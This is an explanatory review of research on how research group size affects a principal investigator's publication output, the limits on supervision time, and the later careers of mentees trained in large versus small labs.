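One remedy is to compare each lead with the same lead in other years. If B's group grows from eight members to 11, its output rises from 16 papers to 19. That is one paper per person, the true effect, because B's own ability is the same before and after. Statisticians do this for many leads at once by giving each a separate starting level:

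papers of lead i in year t = a_i + β × members of lead i in year t + other influences

The term a_i accounts for everything about a lead that stays constant. Records like those of MIT Biology suit this method because they cover each PI for about 12 years on average.

Comparing a lab with itself over time doesn't control for changes in its lead. A PI who has just had an excellent idea may win a grant, hire three people and publish more, although some of the extra papers would have appeared without the new hires. This makes β, the estimated effect of size on output, too high. Errors in the headcount make it too low, and they distort it more than in a comparison between labs, because size usually varies less within a lab from year to year than it does between labs. A study must also allow for the delay before new members publish.

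Fortin and Currie made this kind of comparison for Canadian research grants and found that larger grants did not predictably raise a researcher's impact. This suggests that funding and output are linked partly because productive researchers win more funding. The result may not apply to group size, though, because a larger grant doesn't always pay for more people, and new members may have had too little time to publish.

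### Labour and output at elite universities

Professors at elite American universities publish about twice as much as professors at the least prestigious universities that award doctorates. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, attribute most of the difference to the number of people who work for each professor. They combined records of 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines with 1.6 million publications and federal counts of graduate students and postdocs.

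They first divided each professor's papers into those with a member of the professor's group among the authors and those without. Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they normally publish with their groups, and 1.05 in the other 13. Papers without group members averaged 0.74 and 0.78 a year respectively, so the difference came from papers with group members.

Elite departments also had far more funded researchers, meaning postdocs and graduate students with research assistantships, fellowships or traineeships. Across the 12 disciplines, the most prestigious tenth of institutions averaged 4.2 times as many per professor as the least prestigious tenth. The ratio was 1.4 in psychology and 8.2 in biology. Yet individual group members published at almost the same rate across institutions. This fits the idea that elite professors publish more because they have larger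 groups, not because each member publishes more.

To test whether the workplace affects group size, Zhang and colleagues studied 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. Three to four years after the move, those who went to places with more funded researchers had on average 0.9 more group members than similar professors who went to places with fewer, with an uncertainty of about 0.4. The comparison accounted for discipline, rank, gender, earlier output, earlier group size and the department they had left.

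This is good evidence that group size depends partly on where a lead works, and not only on ability. It is much weaker evidence about what the extra people add, because the test compared group sizes and not the number of papers published. Professors who planned to expand may also have chosen universities where they could, which would make the effect of the new workplace look larger than it is.

Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues missed students who never published with their professor. They had no staff lists for individual labs, so they counted a professor's co-authors at the same address over three years, excluding other professors. If half of a large lab's students published nothing, the lab would look half as large and its output per member twice as high. In the payroll study by Ross and colleagues, fewer than one graduate student in five appeared on any paper or patent within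 about three years, which suggests the error could be large.

In disciplines where groups publish together, professors with more funded labour around them had more papers as last author but no more as first author. Someone else therefore probably wrote up the extra papers, which bears on whether professors are named as authors by custom. A larger lab should produce this pattern, but the professor's own research need not have become any more productive.

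Group members' labour doesn't explain the whole advantage of elite universities either. For each tenth of institutions up the prestige ranking, professors published 0.06 more papers a year with their groups and 0.04 more without them, so about two-fifths of the increase came from papers with no group member as an author. Lighter teaching, better colleagues or abler professors could account for that part. Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that more labour would raise output in proportion is plausible but not demonstrated, because, as they acknowledge, observational data cannot establish cause as a randomised trial would.

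### When a star scientist dies

An unexpected death changes a scientist's circle of collaborators for reasons unrelated to that scientist's own ability. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent academics who died early and suddenly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates then fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover.

MIT News reported that current collaborations were not affected and that the decline appeared only several years after the death. If the loss came only from disruption to joint projects, collaborators should have suffered at once and then recovered as they found replacements. The delay suggests that they lost a source of ideas, which a replacement with the same technical skills would not restore.

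The result supports one part of the case for large groups by showing that an outstanding scientist can raise the output of others. But it measures the effect of losing a leading scientist, not of adding a student. It also does not show that people must work in the same lab to benefit, because collaborators on a paper may come from different groups.

A fall in the collaborators' output may also overstate the loss to science. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star's death, people who had never worked with the star published markedly more in the field, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. These outsiders had apparently hesitated to challenge the field's leader while the star was alive. A study that counts only the output of a dominant scientist's group and collaborators would miss any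 work that the scientist's presence discouraged others from attempting.

### The dismissal of professors in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish professors and others it considered politically unreliable. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the dismissals to estimate how much good professors help their PhD students. Better students ordinarily choose better universities, so their later success doesn't show how much their professors helped. The dismissals removed professors for reasons unrelated to the students' talent.

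Mathematics lost 41 of its 224 professors in 1933 and 1934. Those 41 had produced 47% of the field's output in leading journals, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians, while Hamburg and Munich lost none, so Waldinger could compare how students' results changed in departments with and without dismissals.

A department that loses professors has more students per remaining professor. If its students then do worse, the cause could be crowding or the loss of good teachers. Waldinger could separate the two because departments that lost the same number of professors did not always lose professors of the same quality. Kiel and Königsberg each lost two of their five mathematicians, but average quality rose in Kiel and fell in Königsberg.

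One study followed 690 people who received mathematics PhDs between 1923 and 1938. An increase of one standard deviation in the quality of the professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points (the overall rate was 24%). It raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points (the overall rate was 19%).

According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), Waldinger said his research ruled out higher student-teacher ratios as the explanation for the harm. That ratio counted all the mathematics students in a department, but only about 8% of mathematics students went on to a PhD, and most became schoolteachers. A department could therefore have a high ratio while each professor supervised two doctoral candidates, so the finding does not show that a supervisor can take any number of PhD students.

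The same article presented the work as evidence that PhD students thrive in large groups, and Waldinger recommended large doctoral programmes at a few high-quality universities. The results support sending students to places with excellent professors, but they don't show that the size of the programme helps. A large programme can also consist of small groups if its students are spread across, say, thirty supervisors.

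In *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), Waldinger also tested whether scientists gain from the colleagues around them, which is one of the main arguments for concentrating people. He reported that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who lost colleagues in their own department became no less productive than those who lost none. Losing a co-author reduced output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only when the two had written together in the previous four years.

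These results suggest that working together matters more than working in the same building. But they concern professors in a department, and don't rule out gains between members of one lab, who share equipment and projects. They also show what scientists lose when a collaboration ends, which may differ from what they gain by adding someone new.

### Sudden changes in students and funding

The opening of China offers more direct evidence on this question because it changed how many students different advisors had. Borjas, Doran and Shen (2018), in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*, studied mathematics departments across the United States and found that the Chinese students who arrived after 1978 were more likely to work with professors of Chinese heritage. Those professors gained students because of a political decision in another country, not because they had recently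 published more.

The output of professors with Chinese heritage rose substantially. Doctoral programmes did not grow much, so the new Chinese students took places that American students would otherwise have had. Comparable professors without Chinese heritage ended up with fewer students and published less, and their losses almost exactly offset the gains.

This is the best evidence among these studies that students raise a lead's output, since output rose for advisors who gained students and fell for those who lost them. The simultaneous fall is hard to explain by selection. The gains and losses also offset each other, as one would expect if each student added about as much under one advisor as under another.

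The custom of listing advisors as authors on their students' papers can't explain the whole gain either. Borjas and colleagues found that professors who gained students published more solo papers as well as more co-authored ones. Perhaps the students brought new questions or took over tasks that had taken up their advisors' time.

Professors of Chinese heritage may also have benefited from renewed contact with mathematicians in China, which would make the effect of the students look too large. They may have worked especially well with students who shared their language, so students in general might add less. Finally, mathematicians need no laboratory and seldom run large groups, so the results provide little guidance on what happens when a biologist with a group of 15 hires another person.

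Funding changes usually alter several things at once. Starting in 1991, the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation gave more than $80 million to 51 departments at ten American universities to improve doctoral programmes in the humanities and related social sciences. In *Program Design and Student Outcomes in Graduate Education*, Groen, Jakubson and colleagues (2006) compared these departments with others. Fewer students dropped out and those who finished did so sooner, though the improvements were modest. They attributed the improvements partly to the departments admitting fewer students, but also to better financial support and stronger students. The programme therefore doesn't show how much admitting fewer students helps by itself, and ignoring the other two changes would exaggerate the effect.

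### An experiment that would settle the question

A funder could invite leads to apply for extra posts, remove applicants who could not use them, and choose among the rest by lottery. Winners and losers would then have similar ability, departments and past output on average, so a later difference in output would come from the extra people. Each winner would need the money for about five years, and the researchers running the trial would need to keep counting papers for several years after that.

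They would have to obtain monthly staff lists and count every paper by any member, with or without the lead. They would divide the credit for papers shared with other labs and ask experts to judge a sample of the work without knowing which labs had won. They would also need to follow the students, because a lab could publish more while training each person less well.

To find out whether each extra member adds less output as a group grows, the funder would hold separate lotteries for small, medium and large groups. If an extra member added two papers to a lab of four but none to a lab of 20, only this comparison would show it. Another lottery could offer the same money to scientists who have no group yet, to test whether new leads use it better than established ones.

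The trial would have to be large because output varies so much. Suppose five-year paper totals vary between similar labs with a standard deviation of ten, and one extra member adds two papers. For the usual 80% chance of detecting this effect, the trial would need almost 800 labs. It would need more than 3,000 to detect a two-paper difference between the effect in small groups and the effect in large ones. Giving each winner three posts instead of one would lower the second figure to about 350 if each person added the same amount, but the trial would then measure the combined effect of three people.

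The result would hold only for leads like those who applied for an extra post in their group. Such leads presumably believe they have time to supervise someone else, and a lead who already feels overstretched might gain much less from the same student.

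## How a lead's working hours limit supervision

A professor at a large American research university expects to work about 50 hours a week and to spend about 20 of them on research, including supervising other people's research. If each mentee needs 2.5 hours of the lead's time a week, 20 hours is enough for eight mentees. The 2.5-hour figure is uncertain because surveys show roughly how much time students get, which is usually less than that, but not how much they need.

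### How principal investigators spend their week

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), 4,175 professors at American institutions expected to spend 39% of a 50-hour week on research and 9% on raising money, which leaves about 26 hours for teaching, administration, clinical work and everything else. British academics seem to work similar hours. According to HEPI's *PhD Life* (2020), the average member of academic staff works 50 hours a week, three more than the average PhD student.

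The share of time professors spent on research varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In a 50-hour week, a professor one standard deviation below the average has about 10 hours for research, compared with about 30 for a professor one standard deviation above it.

PIs also spend much of their research time on paperwork. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, through which American federal agencies and research institutions try to reduce that paperwork, has surveyed PIs about it three times. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) describes the first survey, which invited 23,325 scientists with federal grants in 2005. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) analyses replies to the second from 13,453 PIs. These PIs spent an average of 42% of their federally funded research time meeting requirements instead of doing the research.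 Writing proposals took 15.4%, managing money, staff and compliance after an award took 13.6%, and approvals and reports took the rest of the 42%.

The third survey, in 2018, put the share at 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week (Masucci, *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*, 2025). AAU, an association of American research universities, says more than 11,000 researchers took part. The 2018 survey appears to be the latest, since COGR's *Comment Letter to OSTP RFI Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (December 2025) cites no later one.

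Some of that 44% overlaps with research and supervision. Schneider and colleagues accept that some proposal writing contributes to the research, and their administration category includes managing project staff, which overlaps with supervising them. Still, PIs thought better administrative help could free about four hours a week, enough for one or two more mentees at 2.5 hours each.

All these figures are self-reported. Only 3.3% of the professors Myers and colleagues emailed completed the survey, and the response rate in 2012 was 26%. PIs who resent paperwork may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. Myers and colleagues checked some respondents' reported salaries against public records and found most were close, but people know their salary better than they know how they divide their week. To avoid the effect of unusual weeks, Myers and colleagues also asked professors to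 forecast their hours over the next five years, so some answers may reflect how professors hope to spend their time.

The surveys agree fairly well. In 2012, PIs said research took half their working time, and a decade later research and fundraising together took 48%. This agreement makes the averages somewhat more credible, unless professors misjudge their time in the same way in every survey.

### How much time students get

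Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students around the world, and about half said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them. In the American results, from Nature Portfolio (2025), 273 of 568 students said the same.

Supervisors report somewhat more supervision time than students do. In a 2021 British survey, each PhD student typically received about 60 hours a year (1.2 a week) from the main supervisor and 25 from a second one, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD supervision ‘undervalued’ by UK universities* (2021). Supervisors and students could both be right, because supervisors will count the time they spend reading drafts, while students may count only meetings.

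The official allowance for supervision is a poor guide to the time it takes. The UK Council for Graduate Education (UKCGE) repeated the British survey in June and July 2024 and received 5,174 usable responses (UKCGE, *UK Research Supervision Survey 2024*, 2024). At the launch, the physicist Doug Cleaver described a "systemic mismatch" between the hours supervisors say they spend and the hours their universities allocate (UKCGE, *UK Research Supervision Survey 2024 Report*).

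### Which parts of supervision grow with the group

Supervision consists of several tasks, and an extra mentee adds more to some of them than to others.

| Task | What one more mentee adds | What the group can share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual meetings | One more meeting each time | Announcements and planning that concern everyone |
| Reading drafts and results | All of that mentee's drafts and data | First comments, if members read one another's work |
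| Choosing problems | A lot at the start of a project, little later | Background, if several mentees work on one question |
| Helping with a stuck project | An unpredictable amount, often at short notice | Fixes that another member already knows |
| Career help | Little until the mentee applies for jobs | General advice, but not reference letters |

A group meeting takes about the same amount of the lead's time however many people attend. Suppose a weekly two-hour meeting saves the lead half an hour with each mentee. With three mentees, the meeting takes more of the lead's time than it saves. With four it saves as much as it takes, and with eight it saves a net two hours. It also takes two hours from every member, so it is worthwhile only if they learn something from one another's projects.

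Reading drafts is harder to delegate. Another student can catch a mislabelled graph or a confusing paragraph, but the lead still has to look at the data to judge whether they support the conclusion.

### A budget of hours

The number of mentees a lead has time for is

n = (H − F)/h

where H is the lead's working hours per week, F is the hours committed to other things, and h is the hours each mentee needs. As an illustration, let H be 50, F be 30 and h be 2.5. The lead then has 20 hours for supervision, enough for eight mentees. With 16 mentees, each would get 1.25 hours.

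Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | H | F | h | Mentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 50 | 30 | 2.5 | 8 |
| The lead works 45 hours | 45 | 30 | 2.5 | 6 |
| The lead keeps 8 hours for their own research | 50 | 38 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Each mentee needs half as much time | 50 | 30 | 1.25 | 16 |

A 10% error in the lead's working hours changes the answer by 25%, because only the hours left for mentees change. The first row is also generous, since an F of 30 is about the number of hours the average American professor spends on everything except research. A lead with eight mentees would therefore have no time for experiments, reading or thinking that didn't concern one of them.

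The 1.25 hours in the last row is almost exactly the 1.2 hours that British supervisors report giving each student, but that doesn't show it is enough. Supervisors may give 1.2 hours because students need no more, or because the supervisors themselves have no more time. The formula gives a limit only if h is the amount of time a mentee needs.

Even a correct h would not mark a sudden limit. Sixteen mentees with 1.25 hours each would produce more in total than eight with 2.5 hours each, unless halving the lead's time with each mentee cut that mentee's output by at least half. But the additional eight might achieve more under another lead who had more time for them.

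### Experience, fundraising and delegation

Mentees usually need less help as they gain experience. Suppose a student needs four hours of supervision a week in the first year, three in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. The average is 2.5 hours, so a lead with 20 hours a week for supervision can manage eight students if two start each year. If all the students are in their first year, as in a new group or a short programme, the same lead can manage only five.

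Fundraising works in the other direction, because a larger group needs more money. In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022), professors expected to spend about seven hours a week on fundraising and to bring in about $130,000 a year. At that rate, a mentee who costs $65,000 a year (an invented figure) requires 3.5 hours of fundraising a week, more than the 2.5 hours of supervision. The budget then becomes

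n = (H − F)/(h + f)

where f is the weekly fundraising per mentee and F no longer includes any fundraising. The professors in that analysis had about 27 hours a week for research and fundraising combined. Dividing 27 by 6 gives 4.5 mentees, little more than half the original eight.

This calculation assumes that every additional dollar takes as long to raise as the average one. An established lead may win a large grant with little more effort than a small one, and a student with a fellowship may cost the lead nothing. But *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015) found that PIs in astronomy and psychology spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal, and that those who spent longer were no more likely to win. At that rate, three proposals a year would take about seven hours a week. Winning grants also adds work. Masucci lists multiple grants and more than $500,000 a year in direct costs among the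 factors that increased the administrative load.

Experienced members can take over some of the lead's supervision. Suppose the lead spends two hours a week with a postdoc and one hour with each of two students, and the postdoc spends another 1.5 hours with each student. The lead then spends four hours a week on these three people, so 20 hours would cover five such groups, or 15 people. Each postdoc would lose three hours of research time a week.

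Shared supervision is common in Britain. Clegg and Gower, in *PhD supervisors need better support recognition and reward*, report that 70% of the 3,435 supervisors in the 2021 survey had shared supervision, and 65% thought it gave candidates a better experience. After the 2024 survey, UKCGE urged universities to acknowledge "hidden supervisors", typically early-career researchers, technicians and other staff whose help does not appear in the official allocation. Two supervisors may give conflicting advice, a problem raised in focus groups run by RSVP, a British project on research supervision. The lead then has to spend some of the saved time settling the disagreement.

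The budget can also overstate how much supervision takes away from the lead's own research by treating the two as separate. About 80% of British supervisors said that supervising improved the quality of their research, and 56.5% frequently collaborated or co-authored on their students' publications, according to UKCGE's *The Impact of Supervision on Research Quality*. The supervisors were judging their own work, but the benefit is plausible where the student's project is part of the lead's programme, because an hour spent on that student's results may do as much for the lead's research as an hour alone. The lead benefits less when a student chooses an unrelated subject.

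### Whether more contact improves results

The surveys of contact time measure how students feel about their supervision, and provide no direct evidence that more hours lead to better papers or careers. Contact time is only modestly linked even to satisfaction. In the Nature survey, 69% of students who got less than an hour a week were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, compared with around 82% of those who got more. If the two groups were equal in size, contact time explained only about 2% of the variation in satisfaction. The American results were similar, at 65% and 83%.

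It is also unclear whether the extra contact caused the extra satisfaction. A student whose project is going well may enjoy meetings and ask for more, while one who gets on badly with a supervisor may avoid them. A considerate supervisor may also help in other ways, such as by answering messages quickly or protecting a student from unreasonable demands.

PhD students who meet their supervisor less often are much less likely to think they meet often enough. *Supervision during PhD*, from the Belgian research funder F.R.S.-FNRS, compared students by how often they had meetings. Relative to students with meetings at least once a week, the odds of saying they met "as often as I wanted" were 91% lower for those with one or two meetings a month and 98% lower for those with fewer. If 90% of the weekly group said they met as often as they wanted, for example, about 45% and 15% of the other two groups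 would say so.

This suggests that many students who meet their supervisor only monthly want more time, which is useful for setting h. But students may want more or fewer meetings than would help their work. F.R.S.-FNRS recommends only that students and supervisors aim for at least one meeting a month. It also found that students in the social sciences and humanities were more likely than those in the natural sciences to be content with how often they met.

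A university could test the effect of contact time by relieving randomly chosen leads of teaching, on condition that they spend the freed hours with their existing students. Several years later, it could compare those students' work with that of other leads' students.

### What supervisors consider manageable

In the 2021 British survey, 94% of supervisors did not want more than six doctoral candidates, and 57% preferred three or four. Early-career researchers preferred one or two. At 1.2 hours each, six candidates would take about seven hours a week, so most supervisors set their limit well below what the simple budget allows. Perhaps they have less free time than the budget assumes, or think students need more than 1.2 hours. Many also supervised postdocs or undergraduates, who were not counted in these numbers.

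Other rules of thumb are less systematic. In the Node's *Question of the month* (2015), a discussion on a website for developmental biologists, one commenter had been told that six or seven people was ideal and had overheard someone say that ten was the most they could handle, a third of Hans Clevers's limit. These are all opinions from people with different teaching loads and different numbers of experienced postdocs. They also have an interest in the answer, since heads of large labs are unlikely to say that their labs are too large to supervise.

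## What happens to people trained in large and small groups

Mentees' later careers are a better guide to a good group size than their supervisors' opinions. In chemistry, physics and neuroscience, people who trained in large groups were much less likely to later lead their own group than people who trained in small ones. But those who did become leaders were cited more than leaders who had trained in small groups. Large groups may cause the higher dropout because each mentee gets little of the leader's attention. The difference could also arise if large groups attract more people who want to work in industry, or if the records omit many people who left small groups.

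### How the largest study compared groups

*Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) links records of who trained whom to those scientists' publications. It covers 1.5 million scientists and 1.8 million mentorships, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*. A preprint, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022), uses a smaller sample of 309,654 scientists and explains the method in detail.

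In the preprint, a mentee's group consists of the mentee and everyone who finished training under the same lead up to five years earlier or later. Xing and colleagues ranked all the mentees who graduated in a given year by group size, and called the top quarter's groups big and the bottom quarter's small. They counted a mentee as having "survived" in academia if the mentee had at least one mentee of their own within 25 years of graduating, so the analysis covers only people who graduated by 1995.

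This measure of size can exceed the number of people in a lab at one time. If a lead takes one new student a year and each stays for five years, the lab has five students at a time, but the group has 11 members by this measure. Short stays raise the count further, because a postdoc who leaves after two years counts as much as a student who stays for six. The comparison also leaves out the middle half of mentees, so it doesn't show the size at which survival starts to fall.

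The definition of survival is narrow, since a scientist who publishes for 30 years without training anyone counts as a dropout. But the preprint reports similar results for definitions based on publication records ten years after graduation.

Between the 1980s and 1995, mentees from big groups had a 38 to 48% lower survival rate in academia than those from small groups, Slashdot reports. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* cites the preprint's figures for physics in 1990, when 61% of mentees from small groups survived, compared with 33% of those from big groups. Xing and colleagues found the same pattern at institutions of different prestige, so the higher share of big groups at elite universities doesn't fully explain it.

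Among the survivors, those from big groups had more mentees and more citations per year, and more of them were among the most cited scientists than expected by chance. This last advantage has shrunk. In the preprint, their share of the most cited scientists exceeded the expected share by 35% in chemistry and 38% in physics in the earliest cohorts after 1960, but by only 16% and 18% in the early 1990s.

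### Better survivors but a worse average

Many studies of mentorship follow only people who stayed in academia. This leaves them open to survivor bias, the error of judging a process only by the people who got through it.

Suppose ten people train in large groups and ten equally able people train in small ones. In each set of ten, the weakest would receive 10 citations a year if they stayed in academia, the next 20, and so on up to 100. The best six of those trained in small groups stay, but only the best three of those trained in large groups do.

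| | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|
| People who stay | 6 | 3 |
| Their citations per year | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 80, 90, 100 |
| Average among those who stay | 75 | 90 |
| Average among all ten, counting leavers as zero | 45 | 27 |

Among trainees who stayed in science, those from large groups look 20% better than those from small groups, although nobody learned more in a large group. A student who chose a lab by its successful alumni would therefore prefer a large group, even though trainees there were half as likely to stay in science.

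Losing weaker people doesn't fully explain the real data, though. Among chemists and physicists who graduated between 1990 and 1995, those from big groups were more likely to have more than about five mentees of their own, even when Xing and colleagues included everyone who dropped out. Dropping out cannot raise the proportion of all starters who reach a high level. Big groups may therefore have given some people an advantage, such as contacts or experience of how a large lab runs. They may also have recruited stronger people, or belonged to subfields where most group leaders have large groups. In neuroscience, mentees from small groups were slightly ahead at every level.

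### The matched comparisons

Leads of big groups differ from other leads in many ways, so in their preprint Xing and colleagues also compared mentees in similar circumstances. They sorted mentees into bands for each characteristic, including the lead's publication rate, the lead's career stage, and the mentee's own papers in the first five years. They then matched mentees from big groups with mentees from small groups who were in the same band for every characteristic, dropped anyone without a match, and ran regressions on the rest.

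Training in a big group was still the most significant predictor of dropping out. Mentees were also more likely to drop out if their group leader published more papers per year, and less likely to if they published more themselves early on. Those from big groups again tended to have more mentees of their own later. They were also more likely to reach the top 5% for citations in chemistry and physics, but not in neuroscience.

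Matching mentees on their early papers is questionable because the group may have affected those papers. If a crowded lab delays a student's first papers and the delay ends the student's career, the matched comparison hides part of the harm. Matching also cannot account for unrecorded characteristics, and the preprint did not control for the careers mentees wanted.

Mentees who wrote more papers with their lead during training later had more mentees and more citations. In large groups, mentees who stayed in academia had written more papers with the lead than those who left, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. According to Slashdot's account of the published study, successful scientists from large groups had typically written more papers as first author with the lead as last author.

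Working closely with the lead may stop helping once a scientist should be independent. In *Exaptation* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024), scientists who kept co-authoring with their former lead while becoming independent had less impact, while those who worked with the lead's former collaborators had more. Those whose topics differed moderately from the lead's had the most impact. But the sample included only scientists with at least 20 papers, so it cannot show whether staying close to the lead helps people remain in academia.

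### Whether scarce attention causes the gap

Xing and colleagues suggest that a lead with many mentees has too little time for most of them, while the few who get enough attention do very well. This is plausible because a lead's working hours are limited. In the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025), Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, says only that competition for the lead's time may be the reason.

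Nobody measured attention, however, and the number of joint papers is a poor substitute. A student can meet the lead every week and still have no joint paper because the experiment failed. Leads may also spend more time with students whose projects are already going well, and students who want an academic job may try harder to publish.

Some mentees never wanted an academic post. Large groups may have more industrial funding and contacts, and so attract students who plan to work in industry. Those students would count as dropouts even if they got the jobs they wanted. This could explain much of the gap in chemistry. It is a less convincing explanation for neuroscience, where the gap also appeared even though presumably fewer students were aiming for industry.

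Competition for jobs could also produce the gap. Four students who leave the same lab in the same year have similar skills and may apply for the same posts, and their lead cannot recommend each of them as the best. If a lead can place only about one person every few years, regardless of group size, survival will fall as the group grows, and extra supervision would do little to raise it.

Missing records are a more serious problem because they could make identical labs appear to differ in size and survival. The preprint took its data from the Academic Family Tree, a website where contributors record who trained whom. Contributors may be more likely to enter people who became academics. Suppose two labs each train eight people, and four from each lab go on to head groups. A lab with complete records would appear as a group of eight with 50% survival. If the other lab's records include the four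 academics but only one of the people who left, it would appear as a group of five with 80% survival.

To limit this problem, Xing and colleagues chose the three fields with the most records and accounted for each lead's publications and citations. They also reassigned mentees to leads at random while keeping the group sizes the same. The differences disappeared, so the way they divided the groups did not create the gap, but the records may still be incomplete.

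The gap is large and appears in three fields, so none of these explanations is likely to account for all of it. Scarce attention probably contributes, but the evidence doesn't show how much. To find out, researchers would need complete staff lists, like those from MIT Biology, and a record of what career each mentee wanted on arrival.

### Mathematicians and their students

A mentor's students can fare differently depending on when in the mentor's career they train. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They counted how many students each mathematician later trained, including mathematicians who trained none. To work out how many to expect, they created random versions of the mathematicians' academic family tree that changed who had trained whom but kept everyone's graduation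 date and number of students.

| Students the adviser trained over a career | When the mathematician graduated | Students the mathematician later trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | At any point in the adviser's career | 37% more than expected |
| 10 or more | First third of the adviser's career | 29% more than expected |
| 10 or more | Last third of the adviser's career | 31% fewer than expected |

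The last two rows compare students of the same set of advisers, so lasting differences in ability between advisers are unlikely to explain the contrast. Wars and hiring booms are also unlikely explanations, because the random family trees kept the actual graduation dates. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that prolific advisers may give each student less time as the advisers' careers progress. They also suggest that students who want to train many people may seek out such advisers early in the advisers' careers, while students with other plans come later.

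These results support the idea that attention matters but provide little evidence about crowding. An adviser who trained ten students over 40 years, at four years each, had an average of one student at a time. That adviser's group could easily have been less crowded than the group of an adviser who trained two students at once and then stopped. Training many students is only one measure of success, although in this sample it correlated strongly with publishing more papers.

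### Growing author lists and early careers

Large teams may harm a young scientist's career even if the supervision is excellent, because a hiring committee cannot easily tell who did what on a paper with many authors. The problem may be worst for people who mainly support other people's projects. In *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science*, Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect among people who earned science PhDs in the United States between 1969 and 2004. They used a national survey that also follows people who stop publishing, which avoids a common source of survivor bias.

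Team size here is the average number of authors per paper in a person's field around the year they graduated, so it doesn't describe the person's own research group. The table shows how the rate of each outcome changed with one more author per paper, among people who started their careers in academia.

| Outcome | Change in rate with one more author per paper |
|---|---|
| Getting a tenure-track or tenured post | 25% lower |
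| Getting tenure | 28% lower |
| Holding federal research funding | 11% lower |
| Working outside the field of the PhD | 6% higher |
| Leaving academia | No significant change for men; about 6% higher for women than for men |

Average team size rose from 1.8 to 3.6 authors between 1970 and 2004. On these estimates, that increase is more than enough to explain the fall in graduates' chances of tenure. Men did not leave academia significantly more often, so many people apparently stayed in postdoctoral or other temporary posts.

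Andalón and colleagues used the average for the field because academic rewards depend on how scientists compare with their rivals. They give the example of an exam marked on a curve, where a student who studies longer gets a better mark, but marks stay the same if everyone studies longer. Co-authors may likewise help one scientist publish more without creating more permanent posts. This could explain why *Huge career analysis finds keys to productivity* (Tay, 2026) lists team size among the best predictors of a researcher's later publication rate.

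The estimates may still exaggerate the harm from larger teams. They allow for differences between seven broad areas of science but not between all 217 narrower fields. They therefore partly compare, for example, particle physicists with geologists, whose job prospects may differ for reasons other than team size. Team size could also grow fastest in fields that train more PhDs than they can employ.

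If unclear credit is the problem, there are solutions besides smaller labs. Donna Ginther, who co-wrote the paper, told Research Professional News that more information about individual contributions would help, though she also thought more small teams might be better for science and scientists. William Martin, a biologist in Düsseldorf, told the same outlet that outstanding young scientists would do well in large or small groups, but that a small group could make them more visible.

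Comparing trainees from the 1970s with those from the 1990s could make growing groups look more harmful than they were, because other things also changed over those decades. Conti and Liu (2015), in *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function*, found that students and postdocs who joined MIT Biology later in the period from 1970 to 2000 trained for longer, took longer to publish their first paper as first author, and published fewer such papers. Their papers had more authors, mainly because they collaborated more with scientists outside the lab. Conti and Liu point to the growing burden of knowledge that Jones described and to the shortage of permanent academic posts. Xing and colleagues reduced the influence of such changes by ranking mentees only against others who graduated in the same year.

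### Whether postdocs make up for a busy lead

Postdocs and senior students can teach much of what a principal investigator has no time to teach. Feldon, Roksa and colleagues followed 336 PhD students in the biological sciences at 53 American institutions. According to Wayne State University's *Study finds postdoc mentors have more impact on student development*, students were five times as likely to improve their research skills over a year if postdocs took an active part in lab discussions, and 4.5 times as likely if senior students did. The principal investigator's own lab work and mentoring did not significantly predict improvement.

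PIs still matter, because they choose the postdocs and decide how the lab runs its discussions. If most of the PIs gave similar amounts of help, the study could not have detected its effect. Labs where postdocs speak up may also be better places to learn for other reasons.

In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 students said they learned the techniques they needed mainly from postdocs or more senior students.

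Colleagues can make up for some other failings too. In *Mentoring practices that predict doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort*, support from the wider research community reduced or closed the gaps between students with less helpful advisers and other students, but money and recommendation letters came mainly from the adviser. This may explain how large groups can teach research well and still have low survival rates. A postdoc can show a student how to run an experiment, but a hiring committee will want to hear from the group's lead, who may barely know the student.

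Some successful scientists say that having a busy PI helped them become independent. *Becoming Biomedical Faculty*, a study of 40 people who had succeeded in pursuing academic careers, includes accounts of learning to work around a PI's limited availability. Survivor bias affects these accounts too, because the sample would not include someone who left science after months without guidance.

### Survivors per lead and survivors per mentee

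One argument for large groups is that each lead trains more future leads. At the 1990 survival rates for physics, a small group of three mentees would produce 1.8 survivors and a large group of 12 would produce 4.0. If good leads are scarce, a funder might accept a higher dropout rate in exchange for more survivors per lead. Survivors from large groups also have better citation records, but harsher selection could explain this even if large groups don't train people better.

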